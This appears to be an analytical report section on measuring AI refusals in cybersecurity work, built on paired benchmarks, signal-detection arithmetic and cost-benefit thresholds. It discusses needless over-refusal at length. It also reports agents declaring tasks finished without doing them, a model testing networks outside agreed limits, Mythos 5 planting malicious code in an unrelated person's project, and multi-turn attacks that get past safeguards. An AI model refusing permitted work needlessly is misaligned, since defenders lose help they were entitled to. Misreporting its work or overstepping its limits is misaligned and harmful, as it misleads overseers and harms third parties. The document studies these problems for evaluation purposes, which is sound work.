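An agent working alone may produce dozens of messages and commands, and a refusal can appear at any point. Kassianik and colleagues counted a message as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a set list and did not call a tool, or if the provider reported that its content filter had acted. The tool condition makes sense because an agent that writes "potentially malicious" while running its next search is still working. However, an agent can also refuse one step and carry on with the others without the refusal being counted.

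The two benchmarks defined refusal differently. On the Cybench puzzles, a refusal counted only if the run also failed, while on the log investigation any refusal in the transcript counted, even if the agent earned the points. Claude Fable 5's two refusal counts are therefore not strictly comparable. But the investigation used the broader definition, so the difference can't explain why its count was so low.

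Agents also fail in ways that resemble refusal. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking puzzles by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy detector in 30%. Several others gave up on hard tasks, and about 30% of their messages said, in effect, that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Other agents say they lack the necessary tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite missing tools, because its judge could count either as a refusal. A defender who grants access to the missing tools would fix only the second kind.

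Failing to find refusals in long transcripts is weak evidence that there were none. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, searched 650 runs by security agents. Their word-matching rules flagged 21 passages in 14 runs, but they could also flag a model's private reasoning, where it may consider refusing and then go ahead. An AI judge read excerpts from every run twice and found no refusal either time. The agreement between the two readings is little evidence that the judge was accurate, because a judge that always answered "no" would also agree with itself, and the test included no known refusals. In 296 of the runs, the excerpts contained none of the agent's own prose. The researchers therefore don't claim a refusal rate of zero.

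Campbell and colleagues warn that a blocked agent might fail silently and report its task as complete. Their single-reply conversations can't test this, but something similar has happened in simulated AI research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models research tasks to carry out without a user, and a tool for signalling that the work was finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often used the tool without attempting the task. The set-up probably encouraged this, because an agent that stopped without using the tool got an automatic message telling it to continue. After two or three such messages, some agents reconsidered and did the work.

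A tester can look for the same behaviour in defensive work by planting, say, three backdoors on a practice server and asking an agent to remove them all. If one remains, the tester can check the agent's commands to see whether it tried to remove it, and the final report to see whether it says the backdoor is still there. An operator can finish the job by hand if the agent openly declined, but has no reason to look if the agent skipped the backdoor and reported a clean server. A detector that searches for refusal phrases will also miss this silent refusal.

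## Testing harmful and permitted requests together

Even if every reply in the NCCDC data had the right label, the 2,390 conversations could be used to measure only needless refusals, because none of the questions came from attackers. Two models could both refuse 12% of the students but treat attackers very differently. One might also refuse only 12% of attackers, so its refusals would protect hardly anyone, while the other might refuse 95%, and its developer could at least argue that the policy that denied students answers also gave some protection against attackers.

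A tester has to send harmful requests as well to tell these two models apart. The quickest way to get them is to use an existing collection, such as Young and Moody's bank of prompts for malicious code. But a researcher's neat request for ransomware looks nothing like a hurried question from a student whose web server has just gone down. A model could separate the harmful requests from the permitted ones by vocabulary, or even punctuation, and get an excellent score without recognising which answers are dangerous.

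A matched set makes it much harder for a model to score well by reacting only to technical words. For each competition question, the tester writes a harmful request on the same subject, in similar words and at a similar length. For example, "Which startup entry keeps relaunching this program on our laptop, and how do I remove it?" could be paired with "Which startup entry would keep relaunching this program on her laptop, so that she can't remove it?" Both requests use the same technical words, so a model that reacts only to those words will treat both alike. The tester can then score whole pairs, where a model passes if it refuses the harmful request and helps with the other.

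The harmful and permitted requests in a pair must differ somewhere in the text. If an attacker and a defender send identical requests, no model can tell from the words alone which one to refuse, and including the pair would only lower every model's score.

### XSTest, CyberSecEval 2 and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a general test of needless refusals. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running program), and 200 contrasting harmful prompts. Refusing the Python question because of the word "kill" counts against a model, but so does answering the harmful prompts, so a developer can't do well on the test by making the model answer everything.

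In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta applied the idea to security in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*. They kept an earlier set of requests for help with cyberattacks and added "borderline" prompts, which are harmless but may look malicious to a model. They plotted each model's false refusal rate on these prompts against its refusal rate on the attack requests, so the best models appeared in the corner with few false refusals and many correct ones.

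Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts, but CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model for writing code, refused 70%. This model had looked like a success when tested only on attack requests, because it refused them nearly as often as the other leading models did, while earlier CodeLlama models had been unusually willing to help. The average refusal rate on attack requests was 72%. If CodeLlama-70B's rate was close to that, it refused harmless requests about as often as attack requests.

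The attack requests and borderline prompts in CyberSecEval 2 aren't strictly matched. The attack requests follow MITRE ATT&CK categories, while the borderline prompts cover many topics, including defence. Some labels are also debatable. One example in the attack set is a request for a script that scans a network for vulnerable services, though Bhatt and colleagues say that requests to scan a network are sometimes legitimate.

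A month later, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate test prompts at scale, rewriting harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. It also included 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. One would expect this if the models differed mainly in how suspicious a request has to look before they refuse it, and only a little in how well they recognise harm.

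### Anthropic's test of a coding agent

The most detailed current results for security requests come from Anthropic's system cards, which use the Claude Code test described earlier for Fable 5.1. The 61 forbidden requests violate the company's usage policy and include creating malware, writing code to flood a website with traffic and building software to monitor someone without their consent. The 61 permitted requests include interpreting the output of a penetration test. Each request is run ten times, for a total of 1,220 attempts.

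Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October, refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, refused 66.6% and helped with 88.7%. The new model did better on both measures, so it must be better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A model that had only become stricter would also have refused more of the permitted requests.

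Signal detection theory can measure the improvement. It treats the model as if it gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above some threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap because some attacks look innocent and some honest questions look alarming. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' average scores, and it depends on how well the model recognises harm. The threshold is a policy choice, so a developer can move it without improving discrimination.

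The usual formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

H is the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of permitted requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The discrimination score, d′, is 0 for a model that refuses permitted and forbidden requests equally often, and it rises as the model separates them better. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two groups. At c = 0, the model refuses permitted requests at the same rate as it answers forbidden ones. c is positive if the model leans towards helping and negative if it leans towards refusing.

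For Haiku 5.5, H is 84.3% and F is 1.1%, the share of permitted requests it didn't help with. The corresponding z values are 1.01 and −2.29:

d′ = 1.01 + 2.29 = 3.30

c = −(1.01 − 2.29) ÷ 2 = 0.64

For Haiku 4.5, the z values are 0.43 and −1.21, so d′ is 1.64 and c is 0.39. Discrimination has doubled, and the threshold leans slightly further towards helping. The model still refuses more of the forbidden requests than its predecessor did, because the two groups are now so much further apart.

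The change in threshold is less certain than the change in discrimination. Measured as a fraction of the distance between the two groups, the threshold moved from 24% off the midpoint to 19%, a small step in the other direction. Both ways of measuring it are valid, so the safest reading is that Haiku's threshold hardly changed.

### What the formulas assume

The calculation assumes that suspicion is a single score, distributed in a bell curve of the same width for forbidden and permitted requests. Real requests may not fit this assumption. For instance, the forbidden ones could vary more, ranging from blatant malware orders to subtle cases, and then d′ would change somewhat whenever the threshold moved. One pair of refusal rates per model isn't enough to check this, so a tester would have to run the same model at several levels of strictness and see whether d′ stayed roughly constant.

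At least one model has such a setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra to apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. Running the same test under both settings would show how well the formulas describe the model. Having two settings also means that no single value of c describes Astra, because a flagged penetration tester and an ordinary customer face different thresholds.

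The calculation also counts every failure to help as a refusal. Anthropic reports a "success rate" for permitted requests, but a small model might sometimes fail because the task was too hard. Haiku 4.5's true F would then be lower than 11.3%, and part of the apparent gain in discrimination would be a gain in ability.

Finally, when a model makes few errors, a small change in their number can change d′ a lot. Haiku 5.5 failed on only about seven of its 610 attempts at permitted requests. Its d′ would be 3.6 with three failures, 3.0 with 14, and infinite with none. Some models do make no errors in practice, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about elections. Statisticians avoid infinite values by adding half an error to each count, but d′ then depends mostly on the size of the test.

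### Sonnet 5 became stricter

The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model from June 2026, reports results for five models on the same test. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formulas to the published rates.

| Model | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests helped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% | 2.66 | 0.60 |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 2.81 | −0.03 |
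| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% | 3.30 | −0.02 |
| Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% | 3.01 | −0.27 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 3.98 | 0.70 |

Sonnet 5 refused far more of the forbidden requests than Sonnet 4.6, but it also failed to help with about three times as many permitted ones (8.5% against 2.7%). Anthropic calls this a "slight corresponding increase in over-refusals". That description is fair in percentage points, but the increase would not seem slight to the defenders affected.

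Almost all of the change is in the threshold. If Sonnet 4.6 had kept its own discrimination but adopted Sonnet 5's threshold, then by the formulas it would have refused about 91% of the forbidden requests and helped with about 90% of the permitted ones, which is close to what Sonnet 5 did. The remaining gain in d′, 0.15, is no larger than its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), even if all the attempts were independent. Sonnet 5 may discriminate a little better than Sonnet 4.6, but these figures can't establish that.

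Part of the change may have another explanation. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, for example by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. If the grader counts such a question as a failure to help, some of Sonnet 5's failures on permitted requests would be clarifying questions that a real user could have answered.

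Mythos 5 ranks first of the five models by discrimination, but if they were ranked only by their refusals of forbidden requests, Mythos Preview would come first and Mythos 5 fourth. If the developer tightened Mythos 5's refusal threshold until it refused as many forbidden requests as Mythos Preview, the formulas predict that it would refuse about 1.4% of the permitted ones, compared with Mythos Preview's 10.8%.

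The Haiku results are not in this table because Anthropic sometimes changes the test, and it warns in its cards that an older model's score can differ from one card to the next. Comparisons with the newest models need the same caution. In the October results, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the forbidden requests, Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. These rates are lower than those of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The drop could reflect a deliberate move towards helping more defenders, worse recognition of harm or a harder test. Readers would need at least the matching rates for permitted requests to start telling these explanations apart.

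### Results for OpenAI's models and Fable 5

OpenAI's published figures are harder to use. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The article presents this as better refusal of inappropriate requests but also warns that Astra may refuse legitimate security work.

Without a refusal rate for permitted requests, the two figures can't show whether Astra is better than Sol at recognising harm or just stricter. Suppose Sol refused 2% of permitted requests. If Astra had only become better at recognising harm, it could still refuse 2%. If OpenAI had only moved the threshold, the formulas imply that Astra would refuse about 18%, a difference a security team would notice within a morning.

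OpenAI does report results for both harmful and permitted requests in its general safety tests. According to its system card, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. An improvement in both rates means better discrimination, whatever the shape of the curves. But the comparison combines many sensitive subjects, and security could be an exception. In the test by Saebo and colleagues, Astra refused every proof of concept, however harmless the experts had rated it, so it didn't discriminate within that group.

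OpenAI also chose its test conversations in a way that favours the newer model. It built the set around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but different ones, would look better because the set contains the old models' known failures and few of the new model's. OpenAI makes a similar point about its separate jailbreak tests, where the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

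There is evidence that OpenAI moved the refusal threshold for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models for high-risk requests after resistance to jailbreaks worsened. This could restore the refusal rate on attacks while making the models less useful to defenders, and a test with only harmful requests would show a complete recovery.

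An outside test in biology shows how quickly a model's refusals can change. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its external classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The updated version refused every request on the task. That result is welcome, but it doesn't show whether the model can still help someone who designs the screening.

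In an independent test, the UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with its cyber safeguards disabled (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The results therefore show what the model can do but don't measure how often the public version would refuse.

Claude Fable 5 has been tested on both harmful and permitted requests, though in different tests. SC Media reports Anthropic's finding that the product's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the cybersecurity questions asked by Vals AI, an independent testing company. But it rarely refused when Kassianik and colleagues had it investigate an intrusion through logs, so it doesn't block almost all security work, as the first two figures alone would suggest. It seems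 to distinguish log analysis from hacking quite well, but it is much less able, if at all, to tell honest hacking requests from dishonest ones.

### What 61 prompts a side can show

Running each request ten times gives 610 attempts per side, but less information than 610 different requests would. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the nine extra runs would add no information about other prompts. In that worst case, the 95% margin of error on Haiku 5.5's 84.3% would be about nine percentage points each way, compared with about three if all the attempts were independent. The actual margin is somewhere between those two figures.

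The main conclusions hold even in the worst case. Haiku's gain in discrimination would still be nearly three times its standard error, and Sonnet 5's change of threshold would be two and a half times its standard error. Differences of a few points between models would not be reliable. For example, Fable 5.1 helped with 98.4% of the permitted requests in the same test, but a model would get the same result by refusing one prompt out of 61 every time and helping with the rest.

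A refusal rate for each prompt would show how the refusals are spread. An average of 84.3% could mean that the model always refuses about 51 of the forbidden requests and always answers the rest. It could also mean that the model refuses each request 84.3% of the time, in which case an attacker who tried the same request three times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.843³). The repeated runs must have produced these rates, so publishing them would take little work. They would also explain why none of the percentages in the Sonnet 5 table is a whole number of attempts out of 610. Some runs may have dropped out, or the grader may give partial credit.

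The forbidden and permitted requests are equal in number, but the published examples are not matched by subject. The forbidden ones involve malware, traffic floods and covert monitoring, while the permitted ones involve reconnaissance and penetration-test output. A model could do well by learning which subjects are forbidden. A harder test would include a permitted request about monitoring software, such as how to find it on one's own phone, and a forbidden request about reconnaissance.

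Easy permitted requests also inflate the score. Suppose a model refuses 20% of difficult permitted requests and none of the easy ones. If only 10 of the 61 are difficult, its F is 3.3%. With Haiku 5.5's refusal rate on forbidden requests, d′ would be 2.8 for the whole set but 1.8 for the difficult requests alone. The difficult requests are the ones defenders complain about. Anthropic's general safety tests had the same problem. By February 2026 Anthropic had added harder versions because, according to its card for Opus 4.6, the older ones were "nearing saturation".

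The forbidden requests may also be too easy because they don't include an attacker who keeps trying. Fable 5's safeguards stopped everything in the plain test, but an automated attacker that could take 400 turns, and go back a step whenever it was blocked, succeeded in 5.4% of attempts. The same attacker succeeded in 56.6% of attempts against Opus 4.8, which refused 95% of the forbidden requests in the Claude Code test. Anthropic adds that most of the attacker's tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. A d′ value from plain requests therefore describes how a model handles people who are open about what they want.

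### Whose policy, and which layer

Anthropic writes the usage policy, decides which requests violate it, trains the models and runs most of the tests. Therefore, if it wrongly forbids a request, each refusal of that request counts as a success. Labeling errors among either the harmful or the permitted requests make a paired test less accurate.

Anthropic can count a request as permitted when it tests a model and still intend the finished product to refuse it. In the Claude Code test, for example, a model should help to test a website for vulnerabilities. But penetration testing is among the high-risk uses that Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block.

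The test leaves out the classifiers. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, helped with 99.64% of the permitted requests. Judging by Vals AI's result, Fable 5's users got help far less often. Vals AI's questions may have focused more on attacks than Anthropic's 61 did, but a difference that large almost certainly comes mostly from the classifiers. The model's own d′ is of little use to a defender choosing a product if another system makes most of the decisions about which requests to refuse.

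Classifier rules can also depend on distinctions that a test's permitted requests don't cover. Anthropic allows Opus 5 to search source code for security holes at every level of access but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users, because attackers more often search those. A test whose permitted requests all involve source code would miss the false refusal that a defender would get when checking a supplier's program without the source.

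When a classifier blocks Fable 5, an older model often answers instead, so a test of the finished product has to track those answers separately. For this reason, Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A paired test could likewise score both permitted and forbidden requests with and without the older model's answers, since the older model may also answer some of the forbidden ones.

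## Testing whether a model uses context

An honest user and an attacker may send identical requests and differ only in who owns the target or who gave permission. The paired tests described so far change the request itself, so they can't show what a model does in this case. To test that, an experimenter can keep the technical request fixed and change one fact about its context.

Suppose a student in a defence competition asks an agent to check whether any account on a server still has its default password. In one version of the test, an inventory that the agent can read lists the server under the student's team. In another, it lists the server under a rival college. A careful agent should help with the team's server and leave the rival's alone. The experimenter can also change a detail that should not affect the agent's decision, such as calling the same job a "password attack" instead of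 a "password check".

Justified caution should follow the owner and ignore the wording. The table compares it with two other possible explanations for a model's refusals.

| What the experimenter changes | Justified caution | Reaction to alarming words | Refusal of the task for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own team's server, or a rival's | More refusals for the rival's | No change | No change |
| Written permission is current, or ended yesterday | More refusals or questions once it has ended | No change | No change |
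| "Password check", or "password attack" | No change | More refusals for "attack" | No change |
| Polite tone, or curt | No change | Perhaps some change | No change |
| No claim, or "I'm on the blue team" | Depends on who makes such claims | Some change, even on harmless tasks | No change |

A model that refuses every version may be right to do so. Its developer may have decided the task is too dangerous to allow for anyone, and this experiment can't show whether that decision was good.

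The experimenter needs requests that the model refuses only some of the time, because a refusal rate that stays at 0% or 100% doesn't show which details affect the decision. Each version also has to be run several times, since models don't always make the same decision twice. Suppose an agent refused 70% of the time when the server belonged to a rival and 10% when it belonged to the team, while adding the word "attack" raised the refusal rate by five points. Its caution would be mostly justified. If the word raised the rate by 60 points and the change of owner raised it by only five, most of its refusals would be needless.

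### Pairs that differ in one fact

Nobody seems to have published this full experiment for defensive security work, but researchers have run parts of it on office tasks. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of tasks set in a fictional consulting firm. Both tasks in a pair have the same user request, document and tool, but one fact differs, such as whether the user has permission for the action. The model should act in one task and refuse in the other, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

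The researchers tested ten models in April and May 2026, with the deciding fact either hidden or shown:

| What the model did | Fact hidden | Fact shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both halves | 5.8% | 49.3% |
| Acted in both | 55.2% | 13.6% |
| Acted in neither | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Acted only where it should have refused | 4.7% | 0.9% |

With the fact hidden, the two halves look identical to the model, so the 5.8% is due to chance. Showing the fact stopped most of the unauthorised actions but barely changed the number of pairs where the model acted in neither half. Models kept failing at permitted work even when they could see that it was permitted.

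Some of those failures are clearly needless refusals. With the fact shown, models failed 37% of the permitted tasks. In 18% of these failures, the model objected that the data was sensitive, for example by saying "this is HR data", and in another 15% it wrongly claimed that a permission was missing. Together, these two groups make up about 12% of all permitted tasks. Other failures had nothing to do with caution. For instance, 15% of them ended because the model ran out of turns.

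The average also hides large differences between models. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of the unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of the permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the permitted requests and refused just 32% of the unauthorised ones.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, ran a similar test on guardrails, the systems that approve or block an agent's actions. They took 50 operations, such as a refund or a software deployment, and wrote four sets of evidence for each, two that permit the operation and two that forbid it. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 cases, and all three agreed on 186. Experts agreed much less when Saebo and colleagues asked them how dangerous a proof of concept was. Permission seems easier to label than danger, at least when the experts are given all the evidence.

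Two of the eight guardrails judged all 160 test cases correctly, so current models can tell permitted operations from forbidden ones when the evidence is complete. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content, approved all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This is expected, because the operation stays the same and only the permission changes.

Jing and colleagues also found blocks that could be mistaken for caution. In one set-up, a small model let through only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. Many of the blocks happened because the software couldn't read the model's decision. After the researchers forced the model's answers into a fixed format, it let through 71.

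Yang and colleagues tested how earlier refusals, which ought not to matter, affect a model's response to security requests. They took 50 ambiguous requests and placed an invented conversation before each one, in which the assistant had already refused the same request twice. Across eight models, full compliance fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. Someone who asks again after two refusals is arguably slightly more suspicious, but honest people try again too. On 50 clearly benign requests, the invented refusals had almost no effect, and the models fully complied in 397 of 400 cases. So the history mattered mainly where the right answer was already in doubt, and a defender who gets one needless refusal may be more likely to get another in the same conversation.

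### What an unverified claim should count for

The last row of the first table is the hardest to fill in. At NCCDC, models refused questions with some sign of authorisation nearly twice as often as questions without one. Campbell and colleagues treat this as a failure of the models, but refusing more often after a claim of authorisation can be rational if attackers make such claims more often than honest users do.

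Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose that 1% of the people who send a certain request are malicious, and that 50% of them say they have permission. Of the honest people, only 5% bother to say so. Then:

Chance of malice after a claim = (0.01 × 0.50) ÷ (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

Out of 10,000 askers, 100 are malicious, and 50 of those make the claim. Of the 9,900 honest askers, 495 make it. In total, 545 people make the claim, and 50 of them are malicious. Among the 9,455 who don't make it, 50 are also malicious, or about 0.5%.

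A model that refused whenever the chance of malice exceeded 5% would therefore help users who said nothing about permission and refuse those who claimed to have it. With a cut-off of 20%, the claim would make no difference. But over 90% of the people who make the claim are honest, so refusing them all would turn away about ten honest users for each attacker.

The conclusion depends on the ratio between the two claim rates, which is ten to one in this example. If 40% of honest askers and 20% of malicious ones claimed permission, the claim would lower the chance of malice from 1% to 0.5%. Either group could plausibly claim permission more often. An honest analyst may see no reason to mention permission, while an attacker has an obvious motive to invent it. But professional testers often describe a job as background before asking for help with it.

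The ratio can also change once people learn how models respond. Anyone can type a claim, so attackers will start making it if it gets them help and stop if it gets them refused. Linder and colleagues would disregard stated intent altogether, which amounts to assuming a ratio of one. Attackers can't exploit that rule by lying, but it wastes information if the true ratio is far from one.

To find out whether the extra suspicion is rational, someone would have to measure how often malicious and honest people make the claim when they send the same kind of request. The NCCDC conversations can't provide that comparison because nobody in them was malicious. An AI provider could compare accounts that it later linked to real attacks with accounts whose owners it had checked. Investigators would have to establish malice from other evidence, such as a victim's report, without seeing the claim. Otherwise,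 an investigator who distrusted such claims would make them look more suspicious than they are. Even then, the sample would include only attackers who got caught. The provider would also have to count different claims separately, since "I'm on the blue team" may attract different people from a message that names a client and a contract.

The provider would then have to check that the model's reaction fits those rates. It can identify some needless refusals without data on attackers, because suspicion of the user is relevant only if the answer could do harm. A claim shouldn't make a model refuse to explain how to install an update, even if the user probably is an attacker. Kucherenko and colleagues found more refusals when they added lawyers' introductions to harmless prompts. By this standard, the additional refusals were needless, however often people lie about being lawyers.

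### Practice targets with real addresses

In June 2026, Jones and colleagues published a benchmark that applies the idea of context to attacks on websites. They sort targets into three groups. In their view, an agent should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems, and should always be willing to attack obvious practice targets. For all other targets, the decision depends on context, and the researchers acknowledge that most security work is currently in this third group.

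The utility score described earlier, skill multiplied by willingness, is based on 20 small practice websites that each contain a security hole. When these harmless pages appeared under a real organisation's address, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused in all 100 of their runs, so they scored zero. Nova 2 Lite refused 99% of the time.

The same eight models behaved very differently in more realistic settings, where the flawed pages were part of an organisation's working website. Six of them refused 5% of the time or less, and Sonnet 4.5 never refused. Jones and colleagues wanted agents to examine the surroundings, notice that the site was real and then refuse. Agents did this in only 18 of 800 runs. GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of these, but it refused in 62 of its 100 runs, so it usually refused without examining the site. Overall, the models based their refusals on what the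 target appeared to be rather than what it was.

The instructions to the agent also differed between the practice and realistic settings, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. A cleaner comparison is between the same practice page under a local address and under a real organisation's address, with the rest of the task unchanged. Three of the models that refused every page under a real address were generally good at solving the same pages under a local one, so the address had a very large effect.

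An address is evidence of who owns a site, and ownership ought to matter. A chat model that sees only a hospital's address has good reason to refuse. But these agents had tools and could have checked what was behind the address before deciding. What an agent "could know" should include anything it would have learned from a quick, permitted check, and by that measure many of the refusals were needless.

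The utility score can't distinguish an agent that inspects the page, finds it harmless and goes ahead from one that would attack anything. To tell them apart, a tester would have to pair each practice page with a real site at a similar address and, as in *SudoBench*, give credit only when the agent handles both correctly.

### Looking before deciding

Jones and colleagues argue that agents should inspect a target before they decide, for example by reading its pages and security certificate, and then weigh what they find along with the user's stated purpose. This would probably prevent some needless refusals. It would also catch some harmful requests that sound innocent, if the agent acts on what it finds.

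Agents don't always do that. Jones and colleagues stopped runs after the agent's first look at a site and asked it whether the site was real. Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 85% of cases in the realistic setting where it had refused nothing.

In a more serious case, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software project of somebody who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation with the cyber classifiers off. They kept the task fixed and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real, unrelated person. As they added more, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still went on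 with the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it went on with the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

A test of context has to score what the agent does, because the agent may answer questions about the situation correctly without acting on those answers. The experimenter also has to consider whether the agent believes the context is real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware that its surroundings were simulated. An agent that thinks the rival college is invented may attack the college's server in a test but leave a real college's server alone.

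Written limits help, but not reliably. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people doing penetration tests with AI models, describes a model that found a network outside the agreed limits and tested it without being asked. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that every model checking another agent's actions missed fewer forbidden ones when the researchers added a statement of what was permitted. The researchers derived those statements from the answer key, so they were true and complete, which a user's statement may not be.

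Often the agent has to find the deciding fact for itself. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) contains 100 pairs of company tasks in which the request stays the same but a record somewhere in the company's systems determines whether it is allowed. The best of 11 model configurations, GPT-6.2 Astra, handled both tasks correctly in 59.8% of pairs. It explicitly refused or put off 31.8% of the permitted requests, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so with 45.2%. In about six in ten of their failures on permitted work, these models never opened the deciding record, so many of their refusals could probably have been avoided by checking it.

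Gemini 4 Neon had the opposite problem. It completed 91.7% of the permitted work, but in 34.3% of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. It then refused the forbidden action, but it had already read the confidential data. Across all the models, such premature reads made up 78.3% of the violations. That figure is high partly because 42 of the benchmark's 100 tasks restrict what the agent may read. But the problem also applies to network security, where scanning an unknown server to learn who owns it may itself require the owner's permission.

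Part of this problem is easy to fix. In a separate set of tasks with protected records, Zhao and Lin gave four models a short list of the conditions to confirm, without saying whether they were met. Success rates had ranged from 31% to 86% without the list. With it, all four models reached at least 97%, which shows they could apply the rules once they knew which ones to look for.

A checklist can't help if the agent can't see any record of the permission. Jones and colleagues give the example of a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code to test the login page on a staging site, a copy used for trying out changes. Claude refused because it couldn't verify the claim. Inspecting the site might confirm that it belongs to Wikipedia, but not whether the user works there or whether anyone approved the test. Jones and colleagues concede that agents "cannot reliably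 verify legitimate authorization" and add that a user could easily forge a document.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) includes a short proof that better reasoning can't solve this. If two situations give a system identical inputs but only one is authorised, any fixed rule based on those inputs gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one. Deciding at random doesn't help much. A system that approves requests with probability p gets both situations right with probability p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25%. To reliably tell the real engineer from a well-prepared impostor, the model needs information the impostor can't fake, such as the result of an identity check by the provider.

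## Weighing the cost of each error in deployed systems

A model that can't tell a real engineer from an impostor must still either answer or refuse. Which mistake it should risk depends on how likely the user is to be malicious and how much harm each mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that the user means harm, B the benefit lost by refusing an honest user, and H the extra harm done by helping a malicious one. Compared with refusing, helping gains B if the user is honest and costs H if not. On average, it is worth doing if

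(1 − p) × B > p × H

Rearranging this gives a rule for refusing. The model should refuse when

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If H is nine times B, the threshold is 10%. If H is 99 times B, it is 1%.

For the analyst whose malware survives a reboot, H is tiny because any textbook explains startup entries. The threshold is therefore close to 100%, and the model should answer even someone who is probably an attacker. If someone requests a working attack on a power station's controllers, H might be 10,000 times B. The model should then refuse if more than about one asker in 10,000 is malicious, even if nearly everyone it turns away is honest.

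The formula compares full help with no help, but a limited answer can be better than either. Suppose 2% of askers are malicious, and full help is worth 10 points to an honest user (B) but lets an attacker do 990 points of harm (H). Full help then loses 10 points per request on average (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 990). A limited answer that is worth 6 points to an honest user and lets an attacker do 40 points of harm gains about 5 points per request.

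B and H have to be measured in the same unit, but there is no agreed way to compare an analyst's lost hour with a stranger's stolen data.

### Help that attackers can get elsewhere

H includes only the harm the model adds. If an attacker can get the same help from another source, H shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards 100%.

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates this. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, H was close to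 zero.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and it acknowledges that the classifier also flags benign coding and debugging more often. This was a bad trade by the rule alone, but the company was responding to export controls that had cut off all its users' access to the model, a kind of loss that neither B nor H includes.

Other sources of help are rarely perfect substitutes for an AI model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) assesses what AI added to the speed, scale and depth of real attacks. An attacker who could find every fact in a manual may still gain a lot from a model that does the work in an afternoon.

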